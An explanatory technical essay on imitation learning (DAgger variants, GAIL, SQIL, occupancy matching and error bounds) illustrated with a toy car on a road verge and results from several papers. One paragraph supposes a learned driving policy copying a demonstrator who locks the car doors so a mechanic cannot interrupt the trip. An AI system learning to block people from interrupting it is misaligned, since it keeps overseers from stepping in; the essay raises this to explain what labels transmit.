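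HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger") is a 2019 method by Michael Kelly and colleagues. The learner drives while a person watches. The person takes over when things seem to be going wrong and hands control back afterwards. Only the stretches under human control supply new labels, so states that looked fine receive none. The person gets normal feedback from the controls but has to judge when to step in.

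### Does correction explain why robots plan in chunks?

A common explanation for the success of action chunking is that it limits compounding errors by giving the policy fewer chances to go wrong. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a variant of HG-DAgger in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. If the explanation is right, teaching a policy to recover should mainly help robots that look again after every action, so the advantage of longer action sequences should shrink.

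The simulated robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it into a table top and screw it in. Its policy took the last two frames as input and predicted 15 actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues used two scripted demonstrators. One based its actions only on the current and previous states. The other imitated human habits that depend on memory, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps or lining up the leg several times before inserting it.

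The researchers first trained each policy on 200 demonstrations. They tested five settings, in which the robot carried out 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions before observing again. In each setting, they ran the policy and marked by hand the point in each failed attempt when the robot should have had help. They then reset the simulator to that point and recorded the demonstrator's correction. They did this in three rounds, adding 40 corrections and training the policy further in each.

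With the memoryless demonstrator, the corrections shifted the advantage slightly towards shorter sequences, but with the demonstrator that had memory, they produced no noticeable shift. The extra training mainly fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. Policies copying the demonstrator with memory still idled or lined up the leg repeatedly. Two frames can't show how long a pause has lasted, and the corrections contained more pauses.

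Changing the demonstrator had a much larger effect. Policies copying the memoryless demonstrator did best when they took a new observation after every action, while those copying the demonstrator with memory did best with action sequences of intermediate length. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding errors matter but are a secondary reason for using long sequences, at least with 200 or more demonstrations. With only 100, even the policy copying the memoryless demonstrator did best when it carried out four actions at a time. The correction experiment covers a single simulated task, so it is weak evidence about robots in general.

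### When the demonstrator can see more than the learner

In a simulator, a demonstrator can have access to the exact position and speed of everything, while the learner has only camera images. Training the learner to copy such a demonstrator is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of distillation with reinforcement learning from the images alone. In the simulated tasks, a two-legged walker runs, and a dog and a humanoid walk.

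When the simulated bodies moved predictably, DAgger did best on all three tasks. It also learned faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time needed to train the demonstrator. Cloning kept up with DAgger on the easy walker task but fell behind on the other two. As Song and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 50 steps to 450, cloning's losses, adjusted for episode length and prediction error, rose strongly, while DAgger's rose less. They suspect cloning's losses arose mainly because the learner could not represent the demonstrator's policy, since earlier experiments without that mismatch found little dependence on episode length.

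They then added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels. Letting the learner see more past frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

The paper's theory gives a reason. Suppose the camera sometimes shows a misleading picture. If the world moves predictably, the learner can use earlier pictures to work out the true state and what the demonstrator would do. If the world moves randomly, those pictures may reveal little, so the learner can't match a demonstrator who sees the state directly. Reinforcement learning trains the learner to take the actions that earn the most reward given what the camera shows, so the learner doesn't need to match the demonstrator.

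Training the demonstrator with extra motor noise narrowed the mismatch. When the learner's environment had a noise level of 0.2, the best demonstrators to copy were those trained with more noise than that. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues think these demonstrators gave more similar responses to similar states, so confusing two such states did less harm.

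### What the loss on the verge measures

Interactive imitation can therefore produce robust recovery, but DAgger, like NVIDIA's labelled pictures, teaches the learner to return to demonstrated states without an objective that rewards returning. When the toy car has strayed onto the verge, the loss only compares its action with the label "steer back", so training would teach it to carry on just as effectively if the label were "carry on".

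Training a learner to match the demonstrator's labels can still lead it to the wrong place. In a toy experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a demonstrator flying a drone through a forest sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner trained to match the average action flew into the tree. DAgger's corrections didn't help, because the average of the new labels also pointed at a tree. A loss based on the drone's later position would have penalized the crash.

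Ross and colleagues aim to minimise disagreement with the demonstrator on the states the learner itself reaches, but a policy can also lower that disagreement by steering towards states where the demonstrator is easy to copy. For example, a car might make a harmless steering error once every hundred steps, and so disagree with the demonstrator about ten times over 1,000 steps. A second car might disagree only once, by driving straight into a ditch it can't leave, where the demonstrator always gives the same easily copied answer. By this measure the second car is the better imitator, so optimising the measure directly would mean using a bad long-horizon objective over states.

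DAgger doesn't directly optimise which states the policy reaches. Each retraining uses states already in the dataset, where turning towards the ditch counts as an error and the policy gets no credit for how easily it would agree with the demonstrator afterwards. The learner's actions do affect which states the demonstrator labels in the next round, but the training step doesn't account for that. Choosing the best policy at the end can reward a good choice of destination if the engineer validates each policy on its own drives. However, that choice is among perhaps twenty candidates, and the theory doesn't require it, since a policy picked at random from the sequence has the same guarantee on average.

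Other interactive methods score actions by their consequences. Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) replaces the label with the cost that follows if the learner takes an action and the demonstrator then finishes the task. On the verge, "carry on" has a cost one step higher than "steer back", so the loss favours returning because of its consequences. An older method, SEARN, has the current policy finish the task instead, so the score also reflects the learner's own later behaviour.

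After training a policy, engineers can also add a tendency to return to the intended course. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) leaves a robot's policy unchanged but trains a small network to predict how the camera view should change after each action. If the real change keeps differing from the prediction, the system discards the remaining planned actions and steers the next plan towards the expected course. Across 50 simulated tasks, success rose from 65.4% to 73.1%. Simply replanning more often, with about the same computing time per step, achieved 69.4%. Here the tendency to return comes partly from an explicit formula, which guides only one plan at a time.

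### Do the demonstrator's goals enter through the labels?

One might object that DAgger does have a return objective, which the demonstrator passes to the learner through the labels. A driver says "steer back" because she wants to be on the road, and the Mario planner chose its labels by simulating what would happen next.

The objection is right that the behaviour comes from the demonstrator, since one with different aims would give different labels and produce a different learner. But the labels contain the results of planning, and a learner can reproduce those without planning. The Mario learner was four linear classifiers, one for each button, which added up weighted yes-or-no features of the recent game images and actions. It learned to jump free of obstacles from the labels of a planner that searched through possible futures, which the learner itself had no means of doing.

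If the learner had acquired the demonstrator's goal, it should act sensibly where copying the demonstrator doesn't serve that goal. Most of the evidence here suggests that it hasn't. The drone flew into the tree, and the furniture robot repeatedly lined up the table leg when it could have inserted it. Song and colleagues also mention a known weakness of distillation, that it doesn't encourage actions taken only to gather information. A demonstrator who already knows the way never stops to read a road sign, so reading one never appears in the labels, even though a learner that wanted to reach the destination would have a reason to do it.

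These examples involve narrow policies, and a large network trained on many demonstrators and tasks might be different. Such a network may find it easier to predict what people do in unfamiliar situations if it represents what they want. The loss neither requires nor rules this out, because two networks that give the same answers have the same loss, even if only one represents the goal. Reversing the car's controls could help tell them apart, but only after the labelling has stopped. During DAgger training, a demonstrator who noticed the reversal would change the labels, and even the simplest learner would adapt to them.

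From the labels, the learner can also pick up actions that the demonstrator takes to achieve a goal, whether or not the engineer wanted them. If a driver locks the doors whenever a mechanic approaches, so that nobody can interrupt the trip, the learner will learn to lock them too. The labels don't give it a separate goal of finishing the trip, and it would learn to open the doors just as readily if the driver opened them.

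## How does matching the demonstrator's state distribution make a learner return?

Many engineers have recordings of a demonstrator but nobody to label the learner's mistakes. If the learner can practise, in a simulator or in the real world, the engineers can reward it for behaviour that is hard to tell apart from the recordings. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this with a second network called the discriminator.

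### The GAIL loop

1. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the program stores the states it reached and the actions it took.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and on the demonstrator's, and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
3. A formula turns this output into a reward. A common choice is −ln(1 − D), which is near 0 for pairs typical of the learner and grows as they look more like the demonstrator's.
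4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, and the loop starts again.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) uses this notation. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair came from the learner and train the learner to minimize ln D, which is equivalent.

Suppose the toy car still carries on whenever it reaches the verge, and a perfect discriminator takes the car's position as its only input. With γ = 0.99, the car's occupancy is about 50 on the road and 50 on the verge, compared with 100 and 0 for the demonstrator. This makes D about 0.67 on the road and 0 on the verge, and the rewards are 1.1 and 0. The last column below gives the expected discounted total if the car takes the action once and then follows its current policy.

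| Position | Action | Reward now | Total from here on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | Drive on | 1.1 | 55.6 |
| Road | Slip onto the verge | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Verge | Steer back | 0 | 54.5 |
| Verge | Carry on | 0 | 0 |

The immediate rewards don't favour either action in either position, but the totals clearly favour staying on the road and steering back to it. A step on the verge earns 1.1 less than a step on the road. Each action's total includes the rewards from later steps, so this loss also lowers the totals of the actions that led there, by 1% less for each step further back.

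The car has to learn to steer back by trying it in practice and benefiting from what follows, because no label gives that action as the correct one. Ho and Ermon contrast this random exploration with DAgger, in which the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do. GAIL needed about as much practice as it had taken to train the demonstrators by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

### What the loop minimises

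For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner, rescaled to add up to 1. How well this discriminator can separate the two depends only on how much the occupancy measures differ. Ho and Ermon show that its best score is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

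$$D_{JS} = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$$

KL(p‖m) is the average of ln(p/m) over samples from *p*. The divergence is 0 when the two occupancy measures are identical and about 1.39 when they don't overlap. Training the discriminator estimates the divergence, and training the policy reduces it.

The divergence for the toy car's positions is 0.43 if the car keeps driving along the verge and 0.007 if it steers back, but the cloning loss is the same in both cases.

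Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using about 50 state-action pairs from each recorded trajectory. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid body, GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60% of it. On the Reacher task, though, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. These scores cover whole runs, so we can't tell from them how much of GAIL's advantage came from recovering after mistakes rather than making fewer of them.

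### Matching rewards or matching values

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by the moments they match. A moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions, such as the number of steps spent on the verge. The discriminator is trained to find the function whose expected value differs most between learner and demonstrator.

| What the method matches | Example | Learner practises? | Live demonstrator? | Worst-case loss |
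| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards collected on each party's own runs | GAIL | Yes | No | Order of εT |
| Long-run values of actions in the demonstrator's states | Behaviour cloning | No | No | Order of εT² |
| Long-run values of actions in the learner's states, if the demonstrator then takes over | DAgger | Yes | Yes | Order of εHT |

Here *T* is the length of the task and *H* is the recoverability constant, roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to repair a mistake.

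The bound for reward matching takes only a line to derive. Suppose the task has a true cost *c* between 0 and 1 per step, which the learner doesn't know. Let ε be the largest average difference per step that any function *f* with values between 0 and 1 can reveal:

$$\varepsilon = \max_f \frac{1}{T}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)\right|$$

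The true cost is one of these functions, so

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; T\varepsilon$$

Swamy and colleagues scale their functions differently and get 2Tε. GAIL measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, and Swamy and colleagues describe it as solving this matching problem or a related one.

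A method that matches values compares functions that represent all the cost following an action, which can be as much as *T*. Swamy and colleagues rescale every function to a similar range before measuring the error, so in cloning a measured error of ε can represent a real cost of up to *T*ε. Over *T* steps, this adds up to *T*²ε. With DAgger, a mistake adds at most *H* to the cost, so the total is *HT*ε.

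### The same car has different errors

ε measures something different for each method, so the table does not prove that GAIL loses less than DAgger, and much less than cloning, for the same amount of error. Here are simple versions of the three errors for the toy car over 100 steps.

| What counts as error | Car that carries on | Car that steers back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning: wrong actions in the demonstrator's states | 0.01 | 0.01 |
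| DAgger: wrong actions in the car's own states | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Reward matching: extra share of time on the verge | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The car that carries on loses 37 steps no matter how we measure its mistakes. Reward matching has a linear bound because its error already includes the consequences of each slip. The car has to return to the road to get this error down to 0.01, but it can have a cloning error of 0.01 without ever returning.

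A policy with a small reward-matching error can also be much harder to find. Swamy and colleagues imagine a tree in which every action leads to a new branch and the demonstrator always takes the rightmost one. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has over a million routes. Reward matching has to search among whole routes because each choice affects all later states. A method that compares actions in fixed states chooses between two branches at each of 20 points, for a total of 40 options.

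### A fall that nobody can undo

In the CLIFF problem, one wrong action puts the learner in an absorbing state. Suppose a car has a 5% chance of driving into a ravine on the first step of a 200-step trip and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. The error under cloning is 0.00025, because cloning averages the 5% over all 200 steps of a demonstration. The error under reward matching is 0.05, because it also counts the time spent at the bottom of the ravine. The expected loss is 10 steps, which equals both 0.00025 × 200² and 0.05 × 200.

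Matching therefore penalizes the fall in full and gives the learner a strong reason to avoid the edge. It can't teach the car to climb out, because every action at the bottom leads to the same place and the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues warn that neither reward matching nor a live demonstrator solves such problems.

Before a fall, however, matching can make up for labels missing from the recordings, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. For example, the demonstrator may sometimes drive round a bend that the recordings happen to miss, so cloning has no data on which way to turn. One turn leads into the ravine and the other to a straight stretch that the recordings do include. A car that falls never reaches the straight, so matching the later positions favours the correct turn.

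For a class of problems with this structure, their version of adversarial imitation has an expected loss of order min(1, √(|S|/*N*)), where |S| is the number of states and *N* is the number of recordings. This loss doesn't grow with the length of the task, *T*. They also construct problems where every state is absorbing, so no action affects where the learner goes next. Later states then contain no information about which action was right, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to *T*. Their proofs assume finitely many states and no neural networks.

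### What knowing the dynamics buys

A driver who has left the road can get back only if she knows which way the car will go when she turns the wheel. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues use a similar example to explain what a learner gains from knowing the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state.

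Without this knowledge, the worst-case loss of any method grows as |S|T²/N, even if the learner can question a live demonstrator. With it, the MIMIC-MD algorithm reduces the loss to the order of |S|T^1.5/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the exponent of 1.5 in general when there are three or more states.

Knowing the dynamics isn't enough if the learner only matches the raw frequencies in the recordings, as GAIL does in Rajaraman and colleagues' classification. The learner's loss then has a bound of order T√(|S|/N). The table evaluates the three formulas for 10 states and 100 steps, without constants and logarithms, so only comparisons between columns are meaningful.

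| Recordings | Cloning | Matching raw frequencies | MIMIC-MD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Matching raw frequencies does better than cloning when there are few recordings but worse when there are many. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one recording of that state is enough to learn the action. The share of time the demonstrator spends there is much harder to estimate, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many recordings. MIMIC-MD copies the recorded actions and uses the dynamics to simulate where they lead. It relies on raw frequencies only for runs that pass through states missing from the recordings.

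The remaining T^1.5 comes from choices missing from the demonstrations. In the example Rajaraman and colleagues use for their proof, the demonstrator occasionally reaches a state where it chooses between two actions, and its choice can differ from one time step to the next. With perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the learner can predict where each action leads but not which one the demonstrator would take. These uncertainties add up like coin flips, so their combined effect after *t* steps is proportional to √t, and summing this over the task gives T^1.5.

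GAIL starts without a model of the dynamics, so it tries actions and observes where they lead. These samples approximate the knowledge a model would provide, but collecting them takes many trial runs.

### Starting with a reward as well as a policy

Researchers have repeatedly found that cloning the demonstrator before adversarial training does little to reduce the practice a learner needs, because the cloned policy gets worse soon after the switch. Xu, Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (June 2026). Cloning pretrains the policy but not the reward network, which is still randomly initialised, so the early updates train a good policy on a meaningless reward.

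Their remedy is to use the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the initial reward. They assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions exponentially more often, which implies

$$\ln \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s,a) - V(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where *r* is the true reward, *s′* is the next state and *V* measures how good a state is in the long run. Over a whole run, the *V* terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. The logarithm therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward would. The cloned policy approximates π_E, so one round of cloning provides both a starting policy and a starting reward.

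Xu, Chen and colleagues prove that the error from the initial reward then shrinks in proportion to C/(KN), where *K* is the number of training rounds and *N* the number of recordings. *C* is the clone's probability of being in a state divided by the demonstrator's, at the state and time step where that ratio is largest. For the toy car that carries on, *C* is infinite because the demonstrator never visits the verge. Even if the demonstrator had a one in a thousand chance of being on the verge at each step, *C* would be about 630 by step 100.

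On the verge, the initial reward could even favor the wrong action. If the clone carries on there with 99% probability, carrying on earns −0.01 and steering back earns −4.6. Xu, Chen and colleagues claim that the initial reward is accurate only near the demonstrator's states, and they rely on practice to correct the remaining errors. The method speeds up learning close to the recordings, but the learner still has to learn to recover from far outside them during the adversarial training that follows.

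On eight simulated control tasks, with three training runs each, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods. On four of them, including one where a one-legged robot has to hop, it came close to the demonstrator's performance with much less practice. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and less stable on some tasks.

### Where neither party has been

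Once the learner spends time on the verge, the formula for the ideal discriminator gives D = 0 there. In a field beyond the verge that neither car has entered, the formula gives 0/0. No training example comes from the field, so the discriminator's output there doesn't affect its classification loss, and the reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Some extrapolation is unavoidable. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment the recordings miss most of the state-action pairs the demonstrator might have produced, and exact matching would keep the learner from visiting them. A car three centimetres from every recorded position would count as lost. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it rewards that car almost as much as one on a recorded line. The same smoothness determines its output for a car in the field, where there is less reason to trust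 it.

Sometimes the learner has almost no incentive to return. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) note in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when the learner behaves very differently from the demonstrator, the discriminator can separate them with high confidence, so the learner receives only tiny, uninformative rewards. If the discriminator's output D is 0.001 at one metre from the road and 0.0001 at ten metres, the rewards are also about 0.001 and 0.0001, so the car gains almost nothing by driving nine metres closer. Using ln D as the reward would clearly separate the two positions, at −6.9 and −9.2, but that reward is always negative, and a reward's sign can create bias when episodes end early, a problem that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses.

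The learner can also be drawn to the wrong states. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes discriminators that distinguish the demonstrator's examples from the learner's by features irrelevant to the task. If all the demonstrations took place in sunshine and the learner practises under cloud, sunlight reliably identifies the demonstrator. A sunny patch of field might then earn the learner more reward than a shaded stretch of road.

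Further training can correct some of these mistakes. If a high reward draws the car into the field, its visits there become examples of the learner's behaviour, and the next discriminator lowers the reward there. This only works for places the car reaches during training. After training, engineers normally run the policy without the discriminator, so a car that ends up in an unfamiliar field depends on how its policy generalises, just as a cloned car does.

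A simplified version of AdRIL, an algorithm by Swamy and colleagues, shows what reward the learner gets outside the demonstrated states. If the learner never sees the same state twice and the reward doesn't generalise between states, each demonstrated point earns 1, points on the learner's earlier runs earn a small negative amount, and everything else earns 0. A car on a stretch of verge it had driven on in earlier runs would therefore earn more by driving into a field it had never visited, whether or not the field led back to the demonstrated road.

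Researchers can also design the reward to be low in unfamiliar states. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) computes a fixed reward from the demonstrations alone. One network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the demonstrator's state-action pairs, and the reward is high where the two outputs are close. The outputs usually differ more on unfamiliar inputs, though the training doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues multiply this reward by a discriminator's output, so a state-action pair has to score well on both. They report better performance and more stable training than with either reward alone on a range of simulated control tasks.

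Multiplying the rewards removes many of the places that would wrongly attract the car, but it doesn't guide the car back to the road. If the reward is near zero throughout the field, the car can learn how to return only from practice runs that happen to reach the road.

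## Is the tendency to return a long-horizon objective?

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives a car zero reward everywhere off the road, yet its learners still get back to the road. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) set out to give the learner a reason to match the demonstrator over a long horizon by encouraging it to return to demonstrated states. Because they state this aim, SQIL is a good case for testing whether return behaviour comes from a long-horizon objective. During training it largely does, but it is much less certain that the trained learner has a goal of its own.

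### How a zero reward can lead back to the road

SQIL stores transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The store starts with the demonstrator's transitions, each with a reward of 1. As the learner practises, SQIL adds the learner's transitions with a reward of 0, even when the learner did what the demonstrator would have done. Each training update draws half its examples from the demonstrator and half from the learner.

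From these examples a network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows action *a* in state *s*. The target for each stored transition is

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where *r* is 1 or 0 and V(s′) is the network's current estimate for the next state. The learner then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. When the toy car steers from the verge onto the road, *r* is 0 but V(s′) is large, so steering back gets a high value.

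Suppose the car never slips and every step that begins on the road earns a reward of 1. Being on the road is then worth 100 at γ = 0.99. These are the totals for a car on the verge, excluding the bonus soft Q-learning gives for varied actions.

| Choice on the verge | Total at γ = 0.99 | Total at γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer back now | 99 | 0 |
| Wait one step, then steer back | 98.01 | 0 |
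| Never return | 0 | 0 |

Waiting one step lowers the total discounted reward by less than a point, while never returning lowers it by 99. At γ = 0 the three choices tie, because none yields any reward on the first step.

The discount factor also sets how far from the road the incentive reaches. At γ = 0.99, a car 100 steps away can still expect a total discounted reward of 37 if it heads straight back. At γ = 0.9, being on the road is worth 10, and the same car can expect 0.0003. Both objectives reward returning to the road, but the second gives a car that far away practically no incentive to do so.

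Reddy and colleagues also derive almost the same training rule from behaviour cloning. They start with the cloning loss and add a penalty:

$$-\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{all transitions}} \left(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\right)^2$$

The first term raises the value of the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's states, but does not constrain values elsewhere. The second penalises any action whose value differs from the discounted value of the state it leads to. Together they spread high values from the demonstrated states to states from which the learner can reach them. With γ set to 1, the gradient of this loss matches SQIL's except for one extra term, which penalises the value of the starting state.

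So an engineer could introduce a return objective without writing down a reward, and might describe the penalty as a regulariser, which stops the network from fitting the recordings too closely. Calling it that does not change the incentive, because the loss still depends on where actions lead.

### Car racing and lunar landing

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL in an image-based car-racing game. All 20 demonstrations began with the car pointing along the track. In the harder version of the task, they started the car at 90 degrees to the track, so it had to make a tight turn before it could do anything the demonstrator had done.

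From the rotated start, the cloned policy scored −45 on average, slightly worse than random actions (−21), and tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. SQIL scored 375, compared with 480 for the demonstrator. SQIL's car turned through the grass, rejoined the track, straightened up and then drove on as in the recordings. From the usual start, the cloned policy scored 698 and SQIL 704, so the cloned policy did poorly only from the unfamiliar position.

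GAIL also has a long-horizon objective, which rewards the learner for being hard to tell apart from the demonstrator. But a version of it performed worse than cloning in both conditions, scoring −97 from the rotated start and −66 from the usual one. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the discriminator was hard to train on images. An objective that favours returning to demonstrated states produces that behaviour only if the learner manages to optimise it.

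Their experiments with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, are more informative because they removed parts of SQIL one at a time. They recorded 100 demonstrations, then trained learners from a starting position that appeared in none of them. The table gives the best success rate over 100 consecutive episodes during training, averaged over five runs. "Usual start" is a separate condition in which the starting position was not changed.

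| Method | Shifted start | Usual start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, corrected for bias from how episodes end | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL without practice data | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with practice data from random actions | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Cloning with the penalty above | 0.66 | 0.89 |
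| Demonstrator | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With γ = 0, success from the shifted start falls from 0.89 to 0.41, so more than half of SQIL's advantage over cloning is due to credit from later steps. Lowering γ also shrinks the action values, which makes the learner's choices more random, but this probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because success from the usual start hardly changes.

The remaining 0.41 is far above cloning's 0.07, and credit from later steps can't explain the difference. At γ = 0, the learner's own transitions only push the values of its actions towards zero. This may stop the network from strongly favouring the same wrong action in unfamiliar states, so that the lander takes varied actions until it happens to enter a descent it can copy. Whatever the cause, a fair amount of recovery is possible without a long-horizon objective, so recovery alone is poor evidence for one.

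A long horizon wasn't enough without suitable experience, either. Without practice data, SQIL succeeded only 12% of the time, because the recordings don't show where actions lead from the new position. Random practice raised the success rate to 47%, and the learner did best when it collected data in the states its own policy reached.

In both games, the SQIL learner practised from the shifted start many times during training, so it could have learned the sharp turn in the racing game as a response to one familiar image. These results show that SQIL can teach a way back that no one demonstrated, but not that its learners would find a way back from somewhere new. Testing that would require starting positions they never met in practice.

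### What happens to the reward as imitation improves

If GAIL's learner becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than guess. Its output is then one half everywhere the two of them go, and the reward −ln(1 − D) is 0.69 at every step. In episodes of a fixed length, such a reward favours no behaviour over any other. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function, and that GAIL recovers only the demonstrator's policy. Other matching methods have the same property. In one that Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse, the best reward is proportional to

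$$\frac{d_E(s,a) - d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where *d* is the share of time that the demonstrator (E) or the learner (π) spends on each state-action pair. If the shares are equal, the reward is zero.

The return objective persists while the learner still makes mistakes, even if its imitation is nearly perfect. The toy car that steers straight back after each slip spends about 99% of its time on the road. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0.503 on the road and 0 on the verge, which gives rewards of 0.70 and 0. The incentive to return is still most of what it was when the car spent half its time on the verge and the reward for a step on the road was 1.1. The reward is flat only across places that both drivers visit equally often. If the car stopped slipping altogether, the discriminator would have no examples from the verge, and its output there would depend on how the network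 extrapolates.

In practice, learners seem to fall some way short of matching the demonstrations perfectly. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated humanoid that had learned to walk by adversarial imitation. With the policy held fixed, a retrained discriminator very quickly learned to tell the humanoid's motion from the demonstrations almost perfectly. A flat reward may therefore be rare outside theory, at least for complicated bodies.

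SQIL's reward also changes during training, even though its ones and zeros are fixed. As the learner improves, more and more of its own transitions look like the demonstrator's but carry a reward of 0. The network has to fit a single value to both kinds. If the loss gives the learner's transitions a weight of λ relative to the demonstrator's, the squared error is smallest when the effective reward is

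$$\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + \lambda\, d_\pi(s,a)}$$

with *d*π now measured over the learner's stored experience. At λ = 1 this is the formula for GAIL's ideal discriminator. At a perfect match it equals 1/(1 + λ), which is the lower limit that Reddy and colleagues give.

The decay barely matters in the two experiments above, which used λ = 0.01 for car racing and λ = 0.000001 for Lunar Lander. The effective reward at a perfect match would be 0.99 in the first and 0.999999 in the second. Even at λ = 1, the setting for all the paper's other tasks, the reward on the road would fall only to 0.5, while the reward on the verge would stay at 0. Steering back would then be worth 49.5 instead of 99, which is still better than never returning, though smaller differences in value make SQIL's choices more random.

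### Matching a share of time and maximising a reward

An agent that maximises a fixed reward for being on the road always gains from another step there, whereas one that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure gains only until it spends the same share of its time on the road as the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator spends 90% of each trip driving and 10% standing at a petrol pump, and the learner can observe only the car's position. If every demonstrated transition earned a fixed reward of 1, the car could stand at the pump for ever and earn the highest possible total. Under occupancy matching, this would be a serious failure. An early method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which minimises the distance between the demonstrator's occupancy measure *d*E and the learner's *d*π, uses the reward *d*E − *d*π. If the car spent 30% of its time at the pump, each step there would earn 0.1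 − 0.3 = −0.2 and each step of driving would earn 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies such problems in general. In a convex Markov decision process, the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. If the function is linear, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. If it is nonlinear, like a distance from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, there may be no fixed reward with the same solutions. The proof uses the fact that every fixed reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

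For example, a demonstrator might leave a roundabout by the left exit half the time and by the right exit half the time. If one exit gives more reward, the best policy always takes it. If both give the same reward, every mixture is equally good, including always going right. So no fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy.

Zahavy and colleagues solve these problems as a game between the agent and a second program that keeps changing the reward. If the first policy always takes the left exit, the next reward favours the exit on the right, so the next policy always goes right. The average of the two policies matches the demonstrator, though neither policy does alone. They show that GAIL fits this scheme, with the discriminator supplying the changing reward. The agent faces an ordinary long-horizon problem in each round, while the overall aim of the game is to match the demonstrator.

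SQIL can behave either way, depending on λ. The table applies the effective-reward formula to a car that never leaves the pump. A step of driving would have an effective reward of 1 in every row.

| Weight on the learner's own transitions (λ) | Effective reward at the pump | Effective reward everywhere at a perfect match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |

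At λ = 1 the car has a strong incentive to drive off, as it would under occupancy matching. With the Lunar Lander setting the car has almost no such incentive, and SQIL comes close to maximising a fixed reward for demonstrated behaviour. Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that a closely related method minimises a difference between distributions. This method gives the demonstrator's transitions a fixed positive reward and the learner's transitions a fixed negative one, so the rewards cancel out when the two match perfectly.

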